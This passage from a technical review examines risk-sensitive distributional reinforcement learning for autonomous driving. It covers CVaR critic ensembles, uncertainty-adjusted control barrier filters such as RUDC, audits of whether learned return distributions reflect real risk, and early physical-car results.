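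Good results in familiar traffic don't show that the uncertainty estimate works. The number of networks and the strength of the random priors made little difference there, but with too few networks or weak priors the agent failed to recognise many of the unfamiliar situations. The limits depend on the size of the rewards, so a new reward function needs new limits. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would need a safety layer underneath.

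EQN measures how much its critics disagree about the mean return, so it can miss disagreement about crashes. Suppose one critic predicts a certain return of 47.6 for going, while another predicts 80 with a 3% chance of −1,000. Their means are equal, so the epistemic variance is zero, but their CVaRs at α = 0.25 are 47.6 and −49.6. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes two measures that would detect this difference: the average Wasserstein distance between the critics' return distributions and the variance of their CVaR estimates.

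### Five critics and a tail

RUDC, which Li and colleagues at Tongji University and the University of Hong Kong presented in September 2026, measures how much five critics disagree about CVaR and passes the result to a safety filter. Each critic estimates the return at 32 quantile levels. With α at 0.25, a critic's CVaR is the average of its eight lowest estimates, and the actor learns the steering and acceleration that maximise the critics' average CVaR. Each critic trains on a random 90% of the recorded steps, so their data mostly overlap and most of the differences between them have to come from their random priors.

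RUDC combines two standard deviations:

epistemic = standard deviation of the five CVaR values

aleatoric = √(average variance within the worst quarter of each critic's returns)

total = √(epistemic² + aleatoric²)

The actor maximises an average, so disagreement does not lower an action's score and affects only the filter. By contrast, the cautious agent in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses the whole set of plausible crash probabilities to choose its route.

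This design may hide danger because all five critics train toward the same target, the average of their predictions for the next state. Suppose one critic predicts −1,000 there and the other four predict 80. If each critic trained on its own prediction, as in EQN, the low estimate would carry back to the current state. With the shared target, all five learn a return of about −136, ignoring discounting, so their disagreement about the next state does not reach the current one. Osband and colleagues say their ensemble carries uncertainty across several steps because its members have separate targets.

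The other is the tail variance, which shrinks as a crash becomes likely enough to fill the tail. In the go-or-wait example, a 3% chance of a crash gives the worst quarter of returns a standard deviation of about 350. If the chance rises to 25%, that whole quarter is crashes and its standard deviation is zero. Real returns vary more than this, but a low total uncertainty can still mean that the critics agree a crash is likely.

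### How the barrier filter works

The filter checks each action the actor proposes against a *control barrier function*, which gives the remaining safety margin and limits how fast that margin can shrink.

1. For each nearby vehicle and road edge, it computes a margin h, the squared distance minus the squared minimum distance. The minimum distance allows for the shape and heading of the vehicles and adds a buffer.
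2. It predicts the change in h over the next step, assuming that the other vehicles keep their speed and direction.
3. It corrects this prediction with a small network that has learned the typical error from 200,000 steps of random driving.
4. It checks that h does not shrink by more than a fixed share, adjusted by an allowance that depends on the critics' uncertainty.
5. If the action fails any check, it substitutes the closest action that passes them all.

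The condition in step 4 is

Δh + w + δ(σ) + λh ≥ 0

where Δh is the predicted change, w the learned correction, δ(σ) the allowance at total uncertainty σ, and λ the permitted share. Without the allowance, and with a correct prediction, h can approach zero but never cross it, because the permitted loss shrinks along with h.

Steering and acceleration affect the distance only through the car's motion, so the prediction must include the second derivative of h. The Taylor variant, RUDC-T, includes it by using the first two terms of a Taylor series, with λ = 0.1. The exponential variant, RUDC-E, sets a condition directly on h and its first two derivatives.

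Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s toward a stopped car 20 m ahead, measured between their centres, and the minimum distance is 5 m. Then h = 20² − 5² = 375. With no allowance and steps of 0.1 seconds, RUDC-T's condition lets h fall by about 37.4 in the next step. At constant speed h would fall by 39, so the filter requires braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, even though steady braking at 3.3 m/s² would stop the car in time. An allowance of 1 reduces the required braking to 3 m/s², and an allowance of 1.6 lets the car keep its speed.

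RUDC calculates the allowance from the critics' uncertainty:

δ(σ) = η(σ₉₅ − σ) for σ below σ₉₇.₅

Here σ₉₅ and σ₉₇.₅ are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the uncertainty distribution, and η sets the strength. Above σ₉₇.₅, the allowance falls twice as fast. The filter is therefore looser than a standard barrier in about 95% of situations and stricter in the other 5%.

This loosening weakens the guarantee. When h is zero, a positive allowance lets h fall below zero, so the car can enter the forbidden zone even if every prediction is correct. The filter is also loosest when the critics are most confident, even if they are wrong. Kamran and colleagues' verification layer, by contrast, keeps its worst-case assumptions however confident the network is.

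Tightening can also fail. In the example, an allowance of −1 requires braking at 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that brake and steering limits can make the filter impossible to satisfy, and they leave this to future work.

### Violations and freezing

Li and colleagues tested RUDC in HighwayEnv at an intersection without traffic lights. In the harder test, the ego vehicle turned left across denser traffic than in training. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen run times out without enough progress. The table gives means over three training runs, with standard deviations for the violations. SAC learns only mean returns. The DSAC here is quantile-based, unlike Duan and colleagues' Gaussian algorithm of the same name.

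| Version | Violations | Frozen | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 35.3% ± 15.8 | 3.3% | 61.3% |
| SAC with an ensemble of critics | 28.5% ± 9.8 | 4.5% | 73.2% |
| DSAC | 21.6% ± 8.1 | 7.1% | 71.3% |
| RUDC without the filter | 15.5% ± 4.6 | 1.2% | 83.3% |
| Fixed filter, Taylor | 3.4% ± 0.3 | 88.1% | 8.5% |
| Fixed filter, exponential | 7.6% ± 3.4 | 83.5% | 9.1% |
| RUDC-T | 7.9% ± 1.6 | 5.8% | 86.3% |
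| RUDC-E | 8.8% ± 2.0 | 4.1% | 87.1% |

Li and colleagues state in their text that the highest violation rate among the versions without a filter is 15.5%, but their table lists 28.5% for the SAC ensemble.

RUDC has the best balance of safety and progress in the table, well ahead of SAC. Adding the Taylor filter to the risk-sensitive policy cut violations by 7.6 percentage points. Freezing rose by 4.6 points and successful turns by only 3.0, so most of the prevented violations became timeouts. About one turn in thirteen still ended in a violation.

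Three training runs are too few to separate the smaller effects from chance. RUDC without the filter had 6.1 points fewer violations than DSAC, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points. The effect of adding the filter is clearer, at 7.6 points with a standard error of about 2.8.

No comparison in the table isolates the effect of CVaR. RUDC without the filter adds both a risk criterion and an ensemble with random priors to DSAC, and both CVaR and learned distributions to the SAC ensemble. Some of its gain could therefore come from better value estimates. The only direct evidence on the risk level is the sweep of α described below.

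The frozen cars do not show that the filter works because it uses uncertainty. Li and colleagues used a grid search to find the exponential filter settings with the lowest violation rate, a measure that favors cars that hardly move, and they tuned the Taylor filter similarly. Replacing these strict settings with an allowance that is positive about 95% of the time would reduce freezing even if the allowance ignored the critics. They did not test a fixed filter with a constant, moderate allowance, which would have been a fairer comparison.

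Training with the filter also seems to matter. The fixed-filter agents barely moved during training, so they gathered little experience of crossing. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, applied a fixed filter only after training. That agent froze in 27.8% of runs, averaged over left turns, right turns and driving straight on. Its collision rate was 2.8%, compared with 10.5% for the same policy without a filter.

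The 2025 system, USDC, reduced freezing to 4.7% with a collision rate of 3.7%. Its filter became stricter as uncertainty rose, but a vote among the critics could overrule it. The planner kept the original action if the share of critics that gave it a higher CVaR than the corrected action exceeded the current percentile of uncertainty, so at the 90th percentile more than 90% of the critics had to rate the original higher. Yu and colleagues note that their barrier covers a single step and ignores changes in the other vehicles' motion. The vote weakens the barrier further because it lets learned estimates override it.

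Li and colleagues also show one unfamiliar scene, in which three crashed cars block the junction. As the ego vehicle approached, RUDC's uncertainty rose sharply and the filter intervened more. The car drove slowly around the crash and reached its goal. The result fits the design, but a single run doesn't show how often this would work. The system took 22 milliseconds per decision on average and always less than 60, well within its 100-millisecond steps.

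### The sweep of α

Li and colleagues trained RUDC with values of α from 0.1 to 1.0. Violations were higher at α = 1, which ignores the tail, and generally fell as α decreased, but very small values made the vehicle treat normal traffic as dangerous and freeze. They chose 0.25 as the best compromise. They report these results only as a plot, so Hoel and colleagues' table above shows more precisely how caution adds time.

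Lowering α affects both the policy and the safety filter in RUDC, because α defines the tail used to compute both the CVaR and the uncertainty that sets the filter's allowance. The freezing may therefore come from the policy, the filter or both. At α = 0.1, the CVaR uses about three of the 32 quantile estimates, which would explain why Li and colleagues saw larger fluctuations in the uncertainty at low α.

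### Limits on predicted events

A planner can predict what other road users will do, or where an obstacle is, and limit the risk of a specific event instead of applying CVaR to learned returns.

Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, had already proposed the kind of limit used in Bernhard's dissertation, on the share of time that the ego vehicle spends inside the safe distance to other vehicles:

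risk = E[time in violation / total time]

Suppose the planner predicts four futures. Three have a probability of 30% each, and in these the vehicle violates the safe distance for two thirds, none and one third of the time, respectively. The fourth has a probability of 10%, and the vehicle violates the distance half the time. Weighted by probability, the risk is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.05, or 35%, so a planner with a limit of 20% has to look for another action. The planner also keeps the predicted collision risk close to zero. Bernhard and Knoll do not set a human-level limit on collisions because human drivers' collision probability is around one in ten million, too small to estimate by sampling.

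At each decision, the planner runs 20,000 simulations that extend up to 11 seconds ahead. It keeps 16 hypotheses about how closely each driver prefers to follow the car in front, and updates their probabilities from the driver's observed behavior. During the search, it raises the penalty for violations whenever the predicted risk exceeds the limit.

Bernhard and Knoll simulated 100 scenarios of entering a freeway and 100 of turning left across two busy lanes. On the freeway, the observed share of time in violation closely matched the limit when the limit was below 80%. Planners that combined violations with other goals in a single reward showed no such relationship. In the left turn, a low limit kept the vehicle from entering the intersection, so it did not use all of its permitted risk.

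Collisions appeared once the limit reached 60%. A version of the planner given the other drivers' true behaviour had no collisions at any setting, so inaccurate prediction caused them. Bernhard and Knoll suggest a limit of at most 40% for the freeway and cite road data in which human drivers violate safe distances 10% to 40% of the time when changing lanes.

An observer can check this limit, but a violation is only a warning sign, and a vehicle that meets the limit can still crash. How closely outcomes match the limit also depends on the prediction model, which had the same form as the simulated drivers' behaviour. Real drivers may behave in ways that none of the 16 hypotheses cover, and the planner would not detect this. RUDC's critics could in principle flag such drivers as unfamiliar, but they don't give a probability that anyone can check. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* examines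 how far such estimates can be trusted. Bernhard and Knoll's planner was also not yet fast enough to run in real time.

Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, apply CVaR to the distance from an obstacle and allow for errors in perception. Their network uses *evidential deep learning*, which means that it outputs a whole family of possible distributions for the obstacle's position. Its model uncertainty satisfies

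model uncertainty = data noise / ν

where ν acts like a count of the supporting observations. The controller takes the region that contains 90% of the plausible distributions and requires a safe CVaR, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes, for every distribution in it. In practice it enlarges the obstacle along each axis by half the range of plausible centres plus 1.75 times the largest plausible standard deviation. If the centre could be off by 0.5 m either way and the largest standard deviation is 0.3 m, this adds about 1 m.

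The controller was tested in CARLA on a parked car, which the network had been trained to recognise, and on a motorcycle, which it had not been trained on, with the laser scanner at an unfamiliar height. Each method was run 100 times per case.

| Method | Car: reached goal | Motorcycle: reached goal | Motorcycle: collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR from five predictions | 93% | 72% | 28% |
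| Worst CVaR in a set of fixed size | 29% | 65% | 2% |
| Worst CVaR in the evidential set | 100% | 95% | 2% |

No method caused a collision with the car. With the motorcycle, using CVaR alone was much safer than using a single estimate but still failed in more than a quarter of runs, because the five predictions did not reflect the network's uncertainty about motorcycles. The fixed set added protection everywhere, but with the familiar car it usually kept the vehicle from reaching its goal. The evidential set grew only when the network was uncertain.

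Keeping the average of the worst 10% of outcomes safe guarantees only that the chance of collision is below 10%, although the controller's added margins make the real figure lower. The guarantee also fails if the true distribution lies outside the evidential set, which can happen if the network doesn't recognise that its input is unfamiliar. Ham and Ahn consider only stationary obstacles, and each optimisation took over 200 milliseconds, about ten times RUDC's average decision time. Handling moving vehicles would also require predicting their paths, which involves the same uncertainty about other drivers' intentions that Bernhard and Knoll try to cover with their hypotheses.

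## Tests of whether learned return distributions report real risk

A planner that picks actions by CVaR relies on the lowest part of each learned return distribution, so that part has to match the returns that would actually occur. Crash counts cannot show whether it does, because CVaR cut collisions even in Bernhard and colleagues' runs with known driver types, where much of the spread probably came from training errors. A more direct test tries the same action thousands of times from one state and compares the returns with the learned distribution. Hari Prasad published such a test in July 2026 for agents that play video games, and found that most of the strongest risk trade-offs predicted by their learned distributions did not exist.

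### Why learned tails can be wrong

Quantile learning can converge to the wrong return distribution even when the policy never changes. After each Bellman update, the program approximates the result with a fixed number of equally likely returns, and the approximation error carries into the next update. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the estimates for a fixed policy converge if the program stores them in a table instead of a neural network. But the values they converge to, called *fixed points*, generally differ from the true quantiles.

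Their example has two states, with rewards of 2 and −1 per step, and γ is 0.9. The highest conceivable return is 20, which requires staying in the first state forever and has probability zero. With two quantiles per state, learning still puts half of the probability on 20, because the upper estimate for the first state takes its target from itself (2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20). The other estimates build on it. With 100 quantiles the fit is very close, although one estimate stays at 20.

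Rowland and colleagues also bound the error, averaged over all quantile levels, by

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

where m is the number of quantiles and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest returns that the rewards allow. Even with the narrower range that the intersection example can produce, −1,000 to 100, the bound is 55 points for 200 quantiles and a γ of 0.95. The mean returns of going and waiting differ by only 7.6 points. CVaR at α = 0.1 could be off by ten times the bound, since all of the error might lie in the lowest tenth.

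A crash risk can disappear entirely in this way. Suppose the ego vehicle creeps past a blocked view for ten steps, with a 0.2% chance at each step that a hidden car hits it, or about 2% in total. The lowest of QR-DQN's 200 estimates is for the 0.25% level, so at the last step no estimate includes the crash. The target at the step before therefore contains only that step's own 0.2%, which is again too small to appear in any estimate, and the same happens at every earlier step. All 200 estimates for the first state then show a safe passage, although four of them should show a crash. A network trained on the total returns of whole drives would not have this problem.

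*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) shows that M equally likely returns cannot represent an event much rarer than one in M, whatever loss they are trained with. In one of its tests, a risky action led to a catastrophe two steps later with a probability of 0.5%, and networks with 128 returns per action misjudged that probability by a factor of more than 100. Adding returns helps only slowly, since locating a catastrophe of probability p took about 10/p returns. That is 2,000 in this test and would be a million for a crash risk of one in 100,000. The paper's own method learns a smooth density instead and came within about 17% of the true probability, but it made the cluster of catastrophic returns far too wide.

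Training data are also scarce in the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) and *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fit a standard curve to the losses beyond a threshold and extend it to rarer ones. This makes sense when losses increase continuously in size, as they do in finance. But a collision scored at −1,000 differs in kind from a delay, so a curve fitted to delays would not predict it. The method would suit a measure such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, which shrinks continuously from a near miss to contact.

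In most applications, the policy changes throughout training, and the learned distribution may keep shifting after the means have settled, as in Bellemare and colleagues' tie-breaking example. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to separate the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the learned spread.

An agent's score does not reveal these errors, because an agent that acts on the mean needs only the mean to be right. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) shows that, for bounded rewards, the method's fixed points give a mean as accurate as desired if there are enough quantiles. In one experiment in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), the learned distribution collapsed, but its mean stayed close to the means from methods that fitted the distribution well. Haußmann and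 Kandemir compared learned distributions with actual returns on four simulated robots. After they removed differences in means, IQN's error ranged from 0.7 to 10.4 times the standard deviation of the actual returns, although the IQN agents scored nearly as well as SAC. C51 did poorly in a similar comparison in *Value Flows* (2025), which describes C51's distribution as noisy, with several peaks.

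### The excess Wasserstein gap

An error in a learned distribution matters to a planner only if it can change a decision. *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026; also appeared as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*) therefore compares the two actions with the highest learned means. If neither dominates the other, the learned distributions imply a trade-off between risk and return, which Prasad calls a risk claim.

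He measures the size of a claim by the *excess Wasserstein gap*:

Δ = W₁(Z(s,a₁), Z(s,a₂)) − |Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)|

Here W₁ is the average absolute difference between the two quantile functions. In the go-or-wait example, going returns 40 more than waiting at 97% of quantile levels and 1,040 less at the other 3%, so

W₁ = 0.97 × 40 + 0.03 × 1,040 = 70

The means differ by 47.6 − 40 = 7.6, so the excess gap is 62.4. Without the chance of a crash, W₁ and the difference in means would both be 40, so the gap would be zero. Prasad proves that the gap is zero exactly when one action dominates the other. Otherwise it is twice the smaller of the two areas between the curves, which here is 0.03 × 1,040 = 31.2.

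The measure has two weaknesses for driving. As long as going has the higher mean, the gap is 2,080 times the crash probability, so a crash risk of one in 100,000 produces a gap of only 0.02. The gap also does not reflect errors that both actions share, so the audit would not detect that the network had understated the danger of two actions equally.

### Restarting the game

Prasad trained 33 agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Fifteen used QR-DQN with 51 quantiles, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. He collected 2,000 states from each agent's play, ranked them by their learned gap and audited 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.

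For each of the top two actions in an audited state, he restarted a saved copy of the game 2,000 times, made the agent take that action and then let it play on as usual. The returns differed only because of randomness in the game, such as where new objects appeared.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, each saved copy included the game's random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and all the claimed risk looked false. The second used only 200 restarts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples from the same distribution nearly always cross somewhere, and with 200 restarts the gap between them averaged about 0.07, above the threshold, in one highly variable state. That version confirmed two thirds of the claims, but all of these confirmations were due to noise.

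The final version confirms a trade-off only if the gap in the actual returns is larger than chance produces between two halves of a single action's restarts. It refutes a claimed trade-off if the learned gap exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gaps consistent with the actual returns. Both tests correct for the number of states tested. Small claimed trade-offs are often neither confirmed nor refuted.

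| Result | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN: strongest claims refuted | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| QR-DQN: other claims refuted | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| QR-DQN: trade-offs confirmed | 0 of 245 | 0 of 245 | 0 of 245 |
| QR-DQN: correlation of learned and actual gaps | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| C51: strongest claims refuted | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN: strongest claims refuted | 64% | 79% | 40% |

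The audit confirmed no trade-offs for C51 or IQN either. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the learned distributions were wide and crossed, with gaps of up to 0.44.

The high refutation rates are only weakly informative. When Prasad randomly shuffled the learned gaps among each agent's audited states and repeated the test, 81% of the strongest claims failed, compared with 79% before shuffling. Any large claim fails where the actual gaps are close to zero. It is more informative that the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of 735 QR-DQN states, although it could typically detect gaps above about 0.07.

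The false predictions seem to come from training itself. They were as common after 500,000 training steps as after 3 million, although the agents' scores nearly doubled. Agents with higher scores did not make more accurate predictions. When Prasad checked a strong prediction against agents trained on the same game from a different random start, the median agent reproduced only 3.8% of its size.

Prasad also tested two pretrained QR-DQN agents on full-size Atari games. All 14 of the strongest claims failed in Breakout, but only 2 of 14 failed in Seaquest, where most of the claims were too small to refute. The agents had trained without the random action repeats used in his test, so the spread of their learned return distributions could not have reflected that randomness.

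### A control with real gambles

An audit that confirms no real risk might be unable to recognise it. To rule this out, Prasad built a ten-step corridor. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip between 0.5 + g and 0.5 − g. Both options have the same mean. The agent can see g, which varies from step to step.

The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and g was zero in the other four. Learned and actual gaps correlated at 0.92. When Prasad compared CVaR choices with the actual returns, the network picked the safer action in 99% to 100% of cases. A version with gambles as small as 0.05 gave similar results, so the small size of any trade-offs in the games does not explain why the audit found none there.

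The control shows that QR-DQN can learn real risk when the risk is visible and common. It also affects how to interpret the near-zero correlations in the games, because no learned ranking could correlate strongly with the actual gaps if those are all close to zero. The games therefore show that the networks produce false alarms, but not that they would overlook a real trade-off.

### Does the learned CVaR pick the safer action?

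Prasad also tested decisions directly, using the states with the strongest claims where the two actions' actual CVaRs clearly differed. He checked how often choosing by learned CVaR and choosing by learned mean each gave the action with the higher actual CVaR. *Regret* is the average amount by which the chosen action's actual CVaR fell short of the better action's. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Agent and game | States | Safer action picked: CVaR, mean | Regret: CVaR, mean |
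|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81%, 44% | 0.20, 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34%, 63% | 0.65, 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52%, 48% | 0.20, 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65%, 71% | 0.45, 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28%, 56% | 0.67, 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36%, 57% | 0.48, 0.24 |

With QR-DQN, choosing by CVaR helped a great deal in Breakout but hurt in Seaquest. With C51, it did worse than choosing by the mean in all three games. With IQN, it did well in Breakout (79% against 42% for the mean), no better than chance in Seaquest, and worse than the mean in Asterix. The samples are small, and QR-DQN's Seaquest result at α = 0.1 is only marginally worse than a coin flip (p = 0.045). The evidence is stronger at α = 0.25, where choosing by CVaR led to the safer action only 24% of the time.

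Actual CVaRs differed even in games where the audit confirmed no trade-offs, probably because one action was better at nearly every quantile level and so also had the higher actual mean. If so, when the mean rule picked the wrong Breakout action 56% of the time, the learned means were in the wrong order and the low quantiles happened to be in the right one. CVaR would then have helped by correcting an error in the means, not by trading some return for safety. The same seems to have happened at the intersection with known driver types. The low quantiles can also be the ones in the wrong order, as they were in Seaquest.

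Prasad found no rule that holds across games for telling when to trust the learned CVaR. A network's success at one kind of junction would therefore not show an operator that its CVaR is reliable at another.

### Repairs that did not work

Training with CVaR did not remove the false claims. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents that used CVaR at α = 0.25 both to act and to choose the next action in the training target. The agents played well, but the audit refuted 88% to 98% of their strongest claims and confirmed no trade-offs. Choosing the next action by CVaR changes which of the next state's estimates enter the target, but the target is still built from the network's own estimates under a changing policy.

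Ensembles helped somewhat. Averaging the quantile functions of five networks trained on the same recorded data reduced the share of refuted claims in the three games from 95% to 81%, from 100% to 98%, and from 95% to 57%. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games. Even if the five networks' errors were independent, averaging would shrink them only to about 45%, which is still large compared with actual gaps close to zero. Ranking states by their estimated gap then selects the largest remaining errors.

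Recalibration fits a curve that converts learned gaps into actual ones. Prasad fitted an increasing curve on some of the audited states and applied it to the rest. This worked well in the corridor, where it kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. In the games, the only curves that reduced the refutation rate shrank the strongest claims to 12% to 22% of their size, so no trade-offs remained. Prasad concludes that the networks lacked information about risk, since an increasing curve cannot improve an uninformative ranking. But where no real trade-offs exist, removing all the claims is roughly correct, so the test cannot show whether recalibration would keep real trade-offs in a game that had some.

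The network's size was not the problem. The same architecture could represent the actual distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly.

### How far the result applies to driving

Driving differs from these games mainly because it involves real trade-offs. In the games, the choice between the top two actions hardly affected the shape of the return distribution. When other drivers' intentions are hidden, going and waiting have differently shaped return distributions, as the gap of 62.4 in the example illustrates. In that respect, an intersection is more like the corridor than like Breakout.

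However, the corridor was an easy case because the agent could see the size of each gamble, the odds were even, and the outcome was immediate. A crash is rare, depends on something the planner cannot see, and may come several seconds after the decision. Haußmann and Kandemir's rare catastrophe, which came two steps after the decision, is closer to a crash, and networks with 128 returns per action missed it.

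In traffic, a false alarm leads to needless braking or to a choice that varies with the random start of training, while a missed risk can lead to a crash. Prasad's results establish that his agents raise false alarms, and the evidence on fixed points and rare events gives reason to expect missed risks as well.

His failed repairs are relevant to Li and colleagues' RUDC planner, which also combines CVaR training with an ensemble. Experiments are needed to show whether its random priors produce more accurate tails. Car collisions doubled when Mavrin and colleagues switched to a low quantile in CARLA, which could be due to a wrongly ordered tail or to a correct tail that VaR summarizes poorly. Restarting the simulator from the states where the two rules chose different actions could distinguish these explanations.

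### Calibration tests of driving systems

A predicted probability is *calibrated* if events predicted at 10% happen about 10% of the time. The nearest test in driving is *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024). They trained a network in the CARLA simulator to predict the probability of a collision within each horizon from 0.1 to 2 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. They trained each prediction to match the prediction for a shorter horizon at a later step, much as Bellman updates train estimates of returns. The training data were 2,000 episodes with deliberately reckless traffic, of which 744 ended in a collision.

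The average difference between predictions and outcomes approached zero during training on episodes the network had not seen. The table shows how often the predicted two-second collision probability reached a given threshold in 50 unseen collisions.

| Time before the collision | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 s | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 88% | 72% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 66% | 38% |

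The average error can be near zero even when predictions are too high in safe states and too low in dangerous ones. Grouping the states by predicted probability and counting the collisions in each group would be a stricter check. The network's predictions also apply to only one fixed way of driving, so they cannot be used to compare going with waiting, though Steinecker and colleagues plan to make them depend on the action. Their approach has an advantage over quantiles because a collision probability is an average, so small risks at successive steps add up instead of falling below the lowest quantile level. In the ten-step example, this kind of network could learn the correct 2%.

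*SRP* (2026) predicts failures of three driving systems from their internal representations. With a two-second window, it scored a moment shortly before a failure higher than an ordinary moment about 83% to 87% of the time. Halving every predicted probability would leave this result unchanged, so it measures how well the scores rank moments by risk, not whether the probabilities are accurate. The paper says that its score distributions do not support calibration across systems.

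*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) audits a driving policy in Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic, but it estimates only the average return. It found that the policy often visited states that the recorded data barely covered, which would matter even more for estimating the tail than for the average. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean using the returns observed in completed drives to keep the learned values from becoming too pessimistic. This does not test whether the low quantiles are right.

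### What a driving audit would need

Computing cost is no obstacle in a simple simulator: Prasad's whole study, with 9.6 million restarts, cost less than $9 in computer time. Each restart would cost far more in a detailed simulator like CARLA, so it is better to start with a simple one. The study's design would need several changes for traffic.

The most important problem is that a saved copy of the scene fixes whether the other driver will yield. Every restart from that copy repeats the same behaviour, much as Prasad's first audit repeated the same random numbers. Suppose the 3% crash risk in the go-or-wait example comes entirely from the 3% of drivers who never yield. All 2,000 restarts from a copy with a yielding driver would end safely, and the correct 3% estimate would fail the audit. Even with 16 saved copies per state, the most Prasad used, there is a 61% chance that all of them contain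 yielding drivers. A driving audit should draw a new driver type for each restart, with probabilities that match what the planner has observed so far.

Ranking states by their learned gap finds false alarms first, but the most dangerous errors are in states where the learned gap is small and the actual gap is large. The audit should therefore also start from states shortly before crashes and near misses. It should include the action that CVaR would pick, which may not be among the two with the highest means. Hard braking, for example, could easily have the third-highest mean.

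After the first action, the vehicle should continue with the policy assumed in the training target. If the risk measure is applied only at execution, that policy is risk-neutral. The real planner would keep choosing by CVaR, so a second set of restarts that does the same would show how much this mismatch matters.

Estimating the probability of a rare crash takes many more restarts. If the probability is 3%, 2,000 restarts give about 60 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 13%. If it is one in 1,000, 2,000 restarts have a 14% chance of producing no crashes, and an estimate accurate to 10% takes about 100,000. If it is one in 100,000, the same accuracy takes ten million restarts for each action in each state.

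*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names the two usual ways around this, extrapolation and *importance sampling*. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used this kind of accelerated test to compare two safety systems. It recorded 66 and 43 collisions in about 7,200 km each, corresponding to 4.1 and 2.4 collisions per million km of ordinary driving. Although crashes were over 2,000 times as frequent as in ordinary driving, the estimated collision rate still took 15,000 simulations to settle. The weights are accurate only if the assumed frequency of each dangerous behaviour is accurate, and those frequencies have to come from data on real drivers.

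## Evidence from physical vehicles and human drivers

The clearest physical tests of policies that act on CVaR used a remote-controlled car and a palm-sized drone, neither of which encountered other traffic. Physical tests include the bumps, delays and sensor errors that simulators simplify, but each run takes time and can break the vehicle. Researchers therefore record crashes in single digits, rather than the thousands possible in simulation.

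### A small car that learns at speed

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale off-road car on an outdoor figure-eight course without pretraining it in simulation. The reward at each step was the car's speed toward the next checkpoint, and the actor chose a steering command and a target speed.

The actor maximises CVaR, and the critic outputs probabilities for a fixed set of returns, as C51 does. To compute CVaR, the program adds up the probabilities from the lowest return upward, caps the running total at α and divides by α:

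Ĉᵢ = min(Cᵢ, α)/α

The differences between successive values of Ĉ are the probabilities of the returns within the tail. (The paper defines α in the opposite direction, so its 0.9 is 0.1 here.) The calculation is differentiable, so the actor can be trained to increase the result. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the policy with the best static CVaR would depend on the reward already collected, but they use one that depends only on the current state.

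RACER trains an ensemble of critics and pools their distributions before taking the CVaR, whereas RUDC averages the critics' separate CVaRs. Suppose five critics evaluate the go-or-wait example with α at 0.1. Four predict a guaranteed return of 80, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a crash, with a return of −1,000. The average of the five CVaRs is −136. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a crash, which makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so its CVaR is −1,000. Stachowicz and Levine proved that the pooled CVaR can never be higher than the average. Pooling would not make a risk-neutral actor more cautious, because the pooled mean equals the average of the critics' means.

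A second mechanism widens the predicted distribution for actions beyond the car's current speed limit and narrows it for actions the car has tried. The limit starts low, and the program raises it during training only when a higher top speed would raise the CVaR. The car therefore speeds up as the critics' uncertainty about fast driving falls.

The baseline was SAC, as used in FastRLAP, an earlier system for learning fast driving on a real car. SAC had four failures during training, two of them above 2 m/s. RACER had two, both at lower speeds. RACER's final policy was 14% faster than SAC's, at 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s, and its lap time was 5.2 seconds compared with 5.9.

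Six failures are too few to show which method is safer. If both methods were equally likely to fail, six failures would split at least this unevenly about 69% of the time. The simulated version of the task, with five training runs per method, gives stronger evidence. Failures there were rollovers, and the table gives the average number during training and the final speed.

| Method | Flat ground: rollovers, speed | Bumpy ground: rollovers, speed |
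|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287, 5.87 m/s | 363, 4.23 m/s |
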